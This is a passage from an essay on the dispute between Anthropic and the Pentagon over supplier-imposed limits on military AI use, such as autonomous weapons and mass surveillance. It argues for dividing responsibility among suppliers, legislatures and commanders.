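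The case for the developer rests on its knowledge of the models. Amodei told the Pentagon that the limits came from understanding how the models behave and fail, and that he was not second-guessing its expertise in operations. An aircraft manufacturer similarly states the speed above which the wings may break, and this is not usually seen as interfering with the air force. The buyer also knows the terms in advance. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* reports that when Judge Rita Lin temporarily blocked the measures in March, she wrote that if the chain of command was the concern, the department "could just stop using Claude".

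This reasoning supports Anthropic's limit on fully autonomous weapons better than its limit on mass surveillance. Harris and Cho quote the company's reasons in *US Federal Government And Anthropic*. Anthropic considered current models too unreliable for fully autonomous weapons, which is a judgment about its own product. It opposed mass surveillance mainly as a violation of fundamental rights, a question on which a software company has no special expertise. Amodei argued that existing law had not anticipated what AI makes possible, but that is a better reason for Congress to act than for each supplier to write its own rule.

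Punishing a supplier for limiting how its technology is used could also leave the military less informed, because a supplier that fears exclusion may soften warnings that commanders need. Seventeen former national security officials told the appeals court that no company can promise safe development "if any safeguard DOD dislikes invites a supply-chain risk designation", according to MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*. The designation has not ended such limits, however. OpenAI says its contracts with the department allow no use of its technology "to direct autonomous weapons systems", as Broadband Breakfast's *Pentagon Hand Caroline Zier Now Leads OpenAI's Limits on Military Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports.

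The most sensible division of responsibility is for suppliers to state what their models cannot reliably do, legislatures to decide what to prohibit for everyone, and commanders to decide everything else and answer for it. The Pentagon can refuse to be bound by a supplier's statement, but a commander who has read it can't claim to have been unaware of the limits it describes.

Neither of Anthropic's limits would have protected the bakery, because a person approved the attack and it involved no surveillance of Americans. A plain warning that the software tends to mistake early-morning deliveries for military supply runs would have done more to protect it.
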